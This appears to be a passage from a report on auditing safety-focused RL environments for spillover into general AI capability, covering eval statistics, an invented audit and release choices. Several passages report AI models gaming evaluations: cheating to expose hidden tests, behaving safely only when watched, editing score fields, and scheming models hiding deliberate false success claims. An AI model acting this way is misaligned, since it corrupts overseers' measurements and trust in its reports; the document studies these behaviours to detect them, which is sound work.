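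Tests of research judgement are still at an early stage. METR added some in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one task a model designs a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score, and in another it scores philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. These tasks are close to the conceptual skills that Redwood Research wants to train. A designer of a conceptual environment would need similar tasks both to show that the skill improved and to check for spillover, and one person would have trouble deciding which of the two a given task measures.

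The designer should switch off safety filters during the tests or count refusals separately. If safety training makes a model refuse more often, the refusals could hide a real gain in ability. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested 20 models on long professional tasks in 11 fields and thinks filters lowered the scores of two leading models, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, the model in third place came first.

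### Tests that are too easy, too hard or faulty

A gain can be hard to detect on a test if the model already got nearly everything right before training. Suppose training multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.56 on every test. A score of 60% would rise to 70%, but a score of 95% would rise only to 96.7%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Very hard tests have the same problem, since a score of 2% would rise only to 3.1%.

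| Original score | After the same improvement | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 1.1 points |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 96.7% | 1.7 points |

Tests for frontier models quickly become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics, saturated in September 2026. In January, METR (2026) announced that its test suite had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. By February, METR considered the larger suite nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

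Those measurements are 50% time horizons, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how imprecise the estimates become near the upper limit. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If an environment doubled a model's horizon in that range, an audit could easily miss it.

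METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the updated suite GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The newer suite should help for a while. SemiAnalysis's tasks, by contrast, are too hard, since the best model completed only 12% of them and every model scored zero in law. A designer should draw tasks from several sources and keep mainly those that the original model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time, plus some harder ones to catch abilities that training might bring out.

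Faulty questions also hide gains. If a test marks correct answers wrong on 30% of its questions, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7, and the highest possible score is 70%. A model that scores 68% then appears to have plenty of room to improve when it has almost none. In January, METR changed or removed tasks because they had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or an easy way for a model to get a high score without doing the work.

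Cheating can distort the score in the other direction. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating included attempts to expose a task's hidden tests, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. An audit should count cheating as failure in its scores and separately report how often each version cheated.

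### How many questions

Suppose two versions of a model each answer an independently chosen set of 500 questions, and each gets about 60% right. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points. The 95% margin for the difference is 1.96 × 3.1, or about 6.1 points, so a 4-point gain in coding would fall well within it.

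Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing them one question at a time. If the second version gets a question right that the first got wrong, the difference is 1. The reverse gives −1, and no change gives 0. If a share *c* of *n* questions changes and the gains and losses balance, the margin is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

With 500 questions and *c* at 10%, the margin is about 2.8 points, less than half the margin for independent questions. To reduce it to 1 point, the designer needs *n* = 0.10 × (1.96 / 0.01)<sup>2</sup>, or about 3,840 questions.

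The 10% figure is optimistic, because a language model can give different answers each time. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions on a test. Two sets of answers from the same model would then differ on a third of the questions, and the margin for 500 questions would be 5.1 points. If each version answered every question six times and the averages were compared, the margin would fall to about 2.1 points, provided the model's chances on individual questions hadn't changed.

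*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the noise from randomness in a model's answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because doing so can change the score and even increase the noise that averaging doesn't remove.

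Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If ten coding tasks use the same codebase, a model that understands it will probably do well on all ten. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, so the test needed nine times as many questions to be as precise as it had appeared. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and counted the six as one. A designer can adjust for related questions with existing software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluations. In a reanalysis of one public comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

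### More questions don't replace more training runs

Suppose scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With five environment runs and five placebo runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/5), or 0.95 points, even with infinitely many test questions. Because there are only ten runs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.31 instead of 1.96, so the margin of error is about 2.2 points.

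To combine the two sources of error, the designer first calculates the average gain for each seed and takes the standard error across seeds. They then calculate the average gain for each question and take the standard error across questions. The overall figure is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{seeds}}^2 + SE_{\text{questions}}^2}$$

This counts some of the randomness in the answers twice, so it slightly overstates the uncertainty, which is the safer mistake in an audit.

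### Showing that a gain is small

The true gain can be large even when an audit finds no statistically significant gain. For example, if the designer asks only 100 questions and finds a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 5, the result isn't significant, but the true gain could well be 10 points. If designers treat a non-significant result as a pass, they can approve almost any environment by asking too few questions.

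The designer should instead choose a limit *L* and try to show that the gain is below it. The environment passes a test if

$$\hat{g} + t \times SE < L$$

where *ĝ* is the measured gain and *t* is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound, which is 1.64 with many runs and 2.13 with five. The left-hand side is roughly the largest gain that is still compatible with the data. In the example with 100 questions it is about 12 points, so the environment would fail unless the limit was higher than that. Tests for equivalence usually also check that a score hasn't fallen by too much. A fall isn't spillover, though a buyer would want to know about it.

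An environment should pass the audit only if it is below the limit on every general test. This rule requires no correction for the number of tests, because an environment that is truly over the limit on even one test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing the audit. A correction is necessary when looking for a gain on any of many tests, since one of them is likely to show a gain by chance.

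Passing the audit reliably takes many test questions. If the limit on capability gain is 2 points, the true gain is zero and 10% of answers switch between right and wrong after training, the designer needs about 1,550 questions for an 80% chance of passing. If the true gain is 1 point, they need about 6,200. Both figures ignore the variation between training runs.

### An invented audit

Suppose a designer audits the rebuilt head-finding environment, using five seeds for each trained version. Before starting, they decide that the environment must raise scores on real interpretability problems by at least 5 points and must not raise any general test score by 3 points or more. The numbers below are invented.

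| Test | Original | Placebo | Environment | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back networks | 30 | 31 | 74 | 34 |
| Real interpretability problems | 20 | 21 | 32 | 23 |
| Unrelated reasoning | 60 | 61 | 61 | 67 |
| Coding | 55 | 56 | 57 | 62 |
| Long agent tasks | 40 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| AI research tasks | 30 | 31 | 32 | 36 |

The general version gained between 4 and 7 points on the last four tests, so all four can detect an improvement. The environment version gained 12 points on real interpretability problems. With a standard error of 1.5, the gain is at least 8.8 points, above the required 5.

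On AI research tasks, the five environment runs gained −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.0 and 5.5 points. The average is 2.0 and the standard error across seeds is 1.05. If the standard error across questions is 0.6, the combined standard error is √(1.05<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup>), or about 1.2. The largest gain compatible with the data is therefore 2.0 + 2.13 × 1.2, or about 4.6 points. The same calculation gives the following results for the other tests.

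| Test | Measured gain | Standard error | Largest compatible gain | Below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Coding | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Long agent tasks | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | Yes |
| AI research tasks | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 | Not shown |

Coding and AI research tasks had the same measured gain. The coding gain is almost certainly real but small enough to pass. The AI research gain isn't statistically significant. An audit that looked only for significant gains would have wrongly flagged coding and wrongly approved AI research.

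The designer could try to settle the matter with a larger audit. If the measured gain stayed at 2 points and the runs varied as much as they did here, showing that the gain was below 3 points would take about 23 seeds and four times as many research tasks. This audit would use fresh runs, because adding seeds to the old ones until the result passes would make a false pass more likely.

Comparing gains by type of task takes less work. Suppose the research tasks fall into four equal groups, and the environment version gained 6 points at diagnosing failed training runs but an average of less than 1 point across the other three groups. The placebo gained 1 point in every group. The extra 5 points on failed training runs probably come from the reward, since testing a suspected cause helps with diagnosing failed runs as well as studying attention heads.

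The designer noticed this group only after seeing the results, so the gain may be a fluke. Kaplan faced the same problem with the two dispositions that had shifted in the preliminary run, and wrote new questions to retest them. If new research tasks confirm the gain, supplying more code won't help, because the spillover comes from the safety skill itself. In that case the environment has failed its audit, and the designer shouldn't release it as one with low spillover. They can redesign it and repeat the audit with new tasks, or restrict who can use it.

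### Ratios and units

Summarising an audit as the ratio of general gain to skill gain can make a failed environment look very good. In the invented audit, the environment version failed even though it gained only 2 points on AI research and 12 on real interpretability problems, a ratio of 0.17. The general version gained 6 and 3, a ratio of 2.

The ratio is easy to distort, deliberately or not. Dividing by the 44-point gain on held-back networks gives 0.05 instead of 0.17, because tasks from inside the environment improved much more than real work. Using percentage gains (7% for AI research and 60% for interpretability) gives 0.11. The ratio is also very uncertain. If AI research gained 4.6 points and interpretability only 8.8, it is about 0.5, three times the headline figure.

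Time horizons can be just as misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Suppose training raises a small model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 on interpretability tasks and from 30 minutes to an hour on AI research tasks. Comparing the tenfold gain with the twofold gain could exaggerate how much more the model improved at the safety skill than at research.

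Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people also make a model's time horizon less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the variation between people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparing success rates on the same tasks is better for an audit because it doesn't require human times.

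Dividing the general version's ratio by the environment version's gives a figure that doesn't depend on the scoring scale. Here it is 2 / 0.17, or 12, so for each point gained in AI research, the environment added 12 times as much interpretability skill as ordinary training did. Scoring the interpretability problems out of 50 instead of 100 would double both ratios and leave the figure at 12. Percentage gains also give 12, since both versions started from the same scores. The figure still depends on the choice of test, and would rise to 33 if held-back networks were used.

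A limit on the ratio of capability gain to safety gain can't replace a limit on the capability gain itself. An environment that added 60 points to the safety skill and 10 to AI research would have the same ratio as the one in the invented audit, 0.17, but five times the spillover.

### Audits by outsiders

The closest thing to a real audit is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

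This audit covered a whole company, and there was no version of Anthropic working without AI to serve as a control. METR had to infer the cause from evidence such as compute records, interviews and staff polls, and it acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. An environment is much easier to audit, because the designer can train the same model with and without it.

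The assessment also shows the risk of letting the audited company control the information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redactions that affected them. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. An outside auditor of an environment should agree beforehand to publish the gain on every test, even if the tasks stay private.

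### What a passed audit doesn't cover

A result for one model may not hold for a larger one. Even if two sizes from the same family show the same gain, the buyer's model may be many times larger than either and may have had quite different training.

The length of training also matters, so the designer can test checkpoints throughout the run and plot the gain on each general test. If AI research scores are still rising at step 200, the audit is weak evidence about what will happen when a buyer trains for 2,000 steps. If they levelled off at step 50, a longer run is less worrying, though a new strategy could still appear later. The results may not apply to a buyer who mixes the environment with other training, because the audit didn't test that combination.

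A capability audit can also miss that a model has learned to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to claim too often that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could edit. In some cases their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved. The tricks could carry over to other tasks to a limited extent, and could spread to other models trained on the cheating model's answers.

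An environment could show a good gain in the safety skill and no unwanted gain elsewhere, yet still teach a model to deceive its graders. The designer can check for this by leaving a fake answer key within reach during the tests and counting how often each of the four model versions opens it. They should also read a sample of the successful attempts, since those are more likely to contain a trick that works.

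Kaplan's results suggest repeating these behavioural tests with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned before answering, training on data in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful made no visible difference to its answers. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased.

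## Deciding what to release and to whom

A company that buys an audited environment will probably mix it with many others and may change it. People who never train on it can still copy the method behind it. The designer therefore has to decide what to release and to whom, with little chance of finding out later how recipients used it.

### The market for environments

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for an Epoch AI newsletter. Many environments come from specialised start-ups, and others come from older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which can quickly find many people to write tasks. AI companies also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly because they have the expertise in some fields, including AI research.

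A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. BlueDot Impact suggests that a company might pay a new seller for about 100 problems, and that two people could build a first batch in a month. That batch would sell for $20,000 to $200,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment start-up, that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. At that rate, fifteen audit runs on 100 tasks at the buyer's scale would cost $3.6 million, far more than the batch would earn. Small sellers will have to audit on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones.

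Buyers check quality, and they mainly want a high reward to mean that the model solved the task. A model asked to fix a bug might instead earn the reward by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Buyers also want the model to succeed at least occasionally, perhaps on 2 or 3% of attempts. If it never does, someone may try the task without seeing the solution to check that it is possible.

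None of the checks described in the interviews measures spillover into general capability, and some buyers want more of it. One researcher asked for tasks that "leverage common skills", and a start-up founder saw it as a drawback of maths tasks that they don't transfer as well to other abilities. Buyers who share this view would value an environment less for having the low spillover that an audit requires.

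### What the environment adds to a mix

Companies have good reason to combine environments, since mixed training has beaten every single-domain source in at least one set of transfer experiments. To find out what environment *e* adds to a mix *M*, a company can train one copy of the model on the whole mix and another on the mix without *e*, then compare their scores *s* on the same test:

$$\text{contribution}(e) = s(M) - s(M \setminus \{e\})$$

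The gain in this leave-one-out comparison can be smaller than the gain in the audit, because the other environments may already have brought out the same abilities. For instance, chat training hardly improved coding in a model that had already trained on maths.

An environment's effect on general capability can be larger in a training mix than an audit of that environment suggests. Suppose a model succeeds on only 1% of its attempts at some hard coding tasks. If it makes eight attempts per group, about 8% of the groups contain a success. If training on head-finding teaches the model to test its guesses, and its success rate on the coding tasks rises to 5%, about 34% of the groups contain one. An audit would record a gain of four percentage points, but in the mix the model could now learn from more than four times as many groups.

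The company also has to decide what to do with the compute that *e* would have used. If it trains on more coding tasks instead, the model without *e* may end up better at coding, which would make *e*'s contribution to general capability negative. If it trains for less time, *e*'s contribution includes the effect of training for longer. The second comparison is probably closer to real use. Barber and Denain report that companies are short of good tasks, so a new environment is more likely to add to the training than to replace other tasks.

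Leaving out one environment at a time can miss spillover when two environments teach the same thing. Suppose each of two reviewing environments adds 4 points to AI research when used alone, and the two together also add 4. Removing either one changes nothing, so each appears harmless. The company should also try removing similar environments as a group.

Random variation is a bigger obstacle. With the 1.5-point variation between seeds assumed for the audit, measuring a contribution to within half a point would take about 70 runs of each mix, before allowing for errors from the test questions. Companies are unlikely to do this with a frontier model. A designer could do it with a small model, with public environments standing in for the buyer's mix, but sellers often don't know what the real mix contains. When Barber and Denain asked one company's founder how much customers used its environments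 for RL rather than for collecting model solutions, the founder thought that would be "pretty hard to answer".

### Changed rewards, settings and tasks

A buyer who has the tasks and the grader can undo most of the designer's choices. A reward that trains only the tokens of the switch-off test takes more work than an ordinary reward for the right answer, and a KL penalty on unrelated prompts discourages the general capability gains that most companies want. A buyer who doesn't share the designer's aim will probably drop both.

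The tasks will change too. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested replacing a task with harder ones once the model solves it about 70% of the time. For head-finding, that could mean larger networks, more tools and longer episodes. Interviewees also expected more demand for long tasks across several applications, but the rebuilt head-finding task allowed only eight function calls.

Some buyers collect successful attempts and train the model to imitate them instead of using RL. One founder said this appeals particularly to companies behind the leaders. With this method, the reward only helps to select the examples, and the model also copies whatever planning and debugging they contain. The earlier experiments gave mixed results on how much this matters. Training on puzzle solutions improved scores in olympiad maths, but training on counterexamples didn't improve them in school maths.

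A designer could prepare for this by auditing the recommended version of the environment along with three careless ones, where the first rewards only final answers, the second drops the KL penalty, and the third trains by imitation. If the environment passes only in its recommended form, the designer should say so whenever they describe it as having low spillover, and should be wary of giving it to anyone who won't agree to use that form.

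### Copying the construction method

The critics who argue that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI research also worry that a method for bringing out better philosophical reasoning could bring out the reasoning needed to build stronger models. Their example is the prompt "let's think step by step". It worked on many kinds of problem, though it had looked like a harmless way to get a model to reflect, and they credit it with helping to inspire today's reasoning models. They add that others can sometimes reproduce a technique from even a vague description.

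This worry seems much stronger for some methods than for others. Supplying working code and keeping episodes short are meant to stop a skill from spreading to other tasks, so they are of little use to a company that wants broad improvement. The company could still use them to train a narrow but dangerous skill, such as diagnosing failed training runs. A grader that could reliably score conceptual arguments would be far more valuable to it. Barber and Denain describe a researcher's complaint that many programs can pass the same tests even though some are better designed, and companies would welcome a way to score such differences. The grader might also score proposals for training stronger models.

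An audit wouldn't detect this danger, because it trains models only on the safety tasks. To test for the danger directly, the designer would have to apply the method to AI research, which would mean building the environment they were worried about. A private test on a small model would limit the risk, though it might be weak evidence about larger ones. The critics recommend inviting public criticism of such projects unless the idea itself is dangerous. They also recommend deciding in advance how to handle dangerous findings.

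### A dispute about selling to AI companies

In November 2025, commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay calling for more people to start AI safety organisations, argued about the value of these environments. One critic replied that the default result would be "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs", and guessed, without much confidence, that these would make things worse. The comments refer to hiring at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, so the critic appears to be habryka, who runs Lightcone.

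The essay's author knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more of these companies would appear within a year or two.

Another commenter thought that building safety-adjacent environments was a poor use of time for people who understand AI safety deeply, but still did more good than harm. Current models often write insecure code or claim to have finished work they haven't, so catching a model doing either is hardly evidence that it is scheming. If models behaved better in general, real misalignment would be easier to notice.

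Suppose, for example, that a model falsely claims success on 200 of every 1,000 tasks out of carelessness, and on 10 more because it is scheming. Any given false claim then has less than a 5% chance of being deliberate. If training cuts the careless claims to 10, the chance rises to 50%, and investigating every false claim becomes practical. But if the training also teaches the model to hide its deliberate false claims, investigators are worse off than before.

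The same commenter saw a downside in making AI companies look more competent than they are and in preventing some of the accidents that might alert people to the danger, but expected the remaining accidents to be more informative. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can always train a model without the safety environments to see what bad behaviour would have occurred, a form of leave-one-out comparison.

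The critic conceded that some environments, such as those for training monitors, might be worthwhile, but expected most to serve as generic training data that makes models more capable. The critic's example of the latter was an environment for navigating Wikipedia, promoted as a way to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

Both sides could be right, because the defence depends on environments that change how models behave, while the criticism is about environments that have only a safety label. An audit could help tell the two kinds of environment apart. If a model trained to navigate Wikipedia makes up fewer facts only when it can look things up, it has mostly learned to search. If it also admits ignorance more often without a search tool, the safety claim is more believable.

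### Choosing who gets it

Publishing the whole environment lets outside researchers repeat the audit and lets small safety groups use the tasks. BlueDot recommends making evaluations easy to find and run so that companies adopt them. A free environment with low spillover might also replace a paid one with more spillover. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg argues that if open projects succeed, sellers will have to offer something much better, or AI companies "can just use the free stuff". But the designer can't withdraw a published environment if a later audit finds a problem.

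Selling to a few chosen companies gives the designer some control at the start. A contract could require the buyer to train only an adapter, keep transcripts out of other training, and share the results of a leave-one-out comparison. Those terms would be hard to enforce, because sellers often deliver an environment as a software package that runs entirely on the buyer's computers. The designer could instead host the tasks and grader, count the attempts, and cut off access if the buyer broke the agreement. Buyers might refuse, since the designer would see the outputs of their unreleased models.

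Companies already restrict environments for commercial reasons. Founders told Barber and Denain that an environment sold exclusively to one customer costs roughly four to five times as much as one sold to several. The interviews describe no other restriction, and they don't show whether exclusivity changes what models learn. An exclusive sale keeps the buyer's rivals from training on the environment but doesn't limit how the buyer uses it.

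If an environment is useful but has failed its audit, sharing it only with safety teams makes more sense. A team inside an AI company could train a specialist and keep its work out of the general model's training data. This depends on the rest of the company respecting that separation, even if the specialist turns out to be good at AI research. Independent safety groups don't have this conflict, but they usually have to work with weaker models. One alignment start-up similarly said it hadn't promised to refuse leading AI companies as customers because its techniques would be worthless unless those companies used them.

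The designer could also publish the evaluation and keep the training tasks private. This protects much less than it seems to. BlueDot explains that others can use the scoring rubric as the reward and the test cases as training tasks. People already do this with well-known benchmarks. Barber and Denain mention that the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on such benchmarks.

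To keep an evaluation from becoming a training environment, the designer has to withhold most of the test cases and run the tests for other people. For head-finding, they might publish the scores and ten sample networks but keep the other networks and the answer key private. A determined company could still build an environment by training its own small networks, and a public score might encourage it to. It would have no particular reason to supply the general code or keep the episodes short, so the skill would spread with more spillover into general capability than if the designer had published the narrow version.

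What to release, and to whom, depends on what others would find hard to build. Researchers have already published methods for rewarding calibration, so openly releasing a calibration environment that passes its audit would give companies little they couldn't get anyway. The head-finding environment failed its hypothetical audit, so the designer could host it for a few safety teams. A grader for conceptual reasoning needs the most care, because a paper explaining how it works could be more useful to companies than the tasks.
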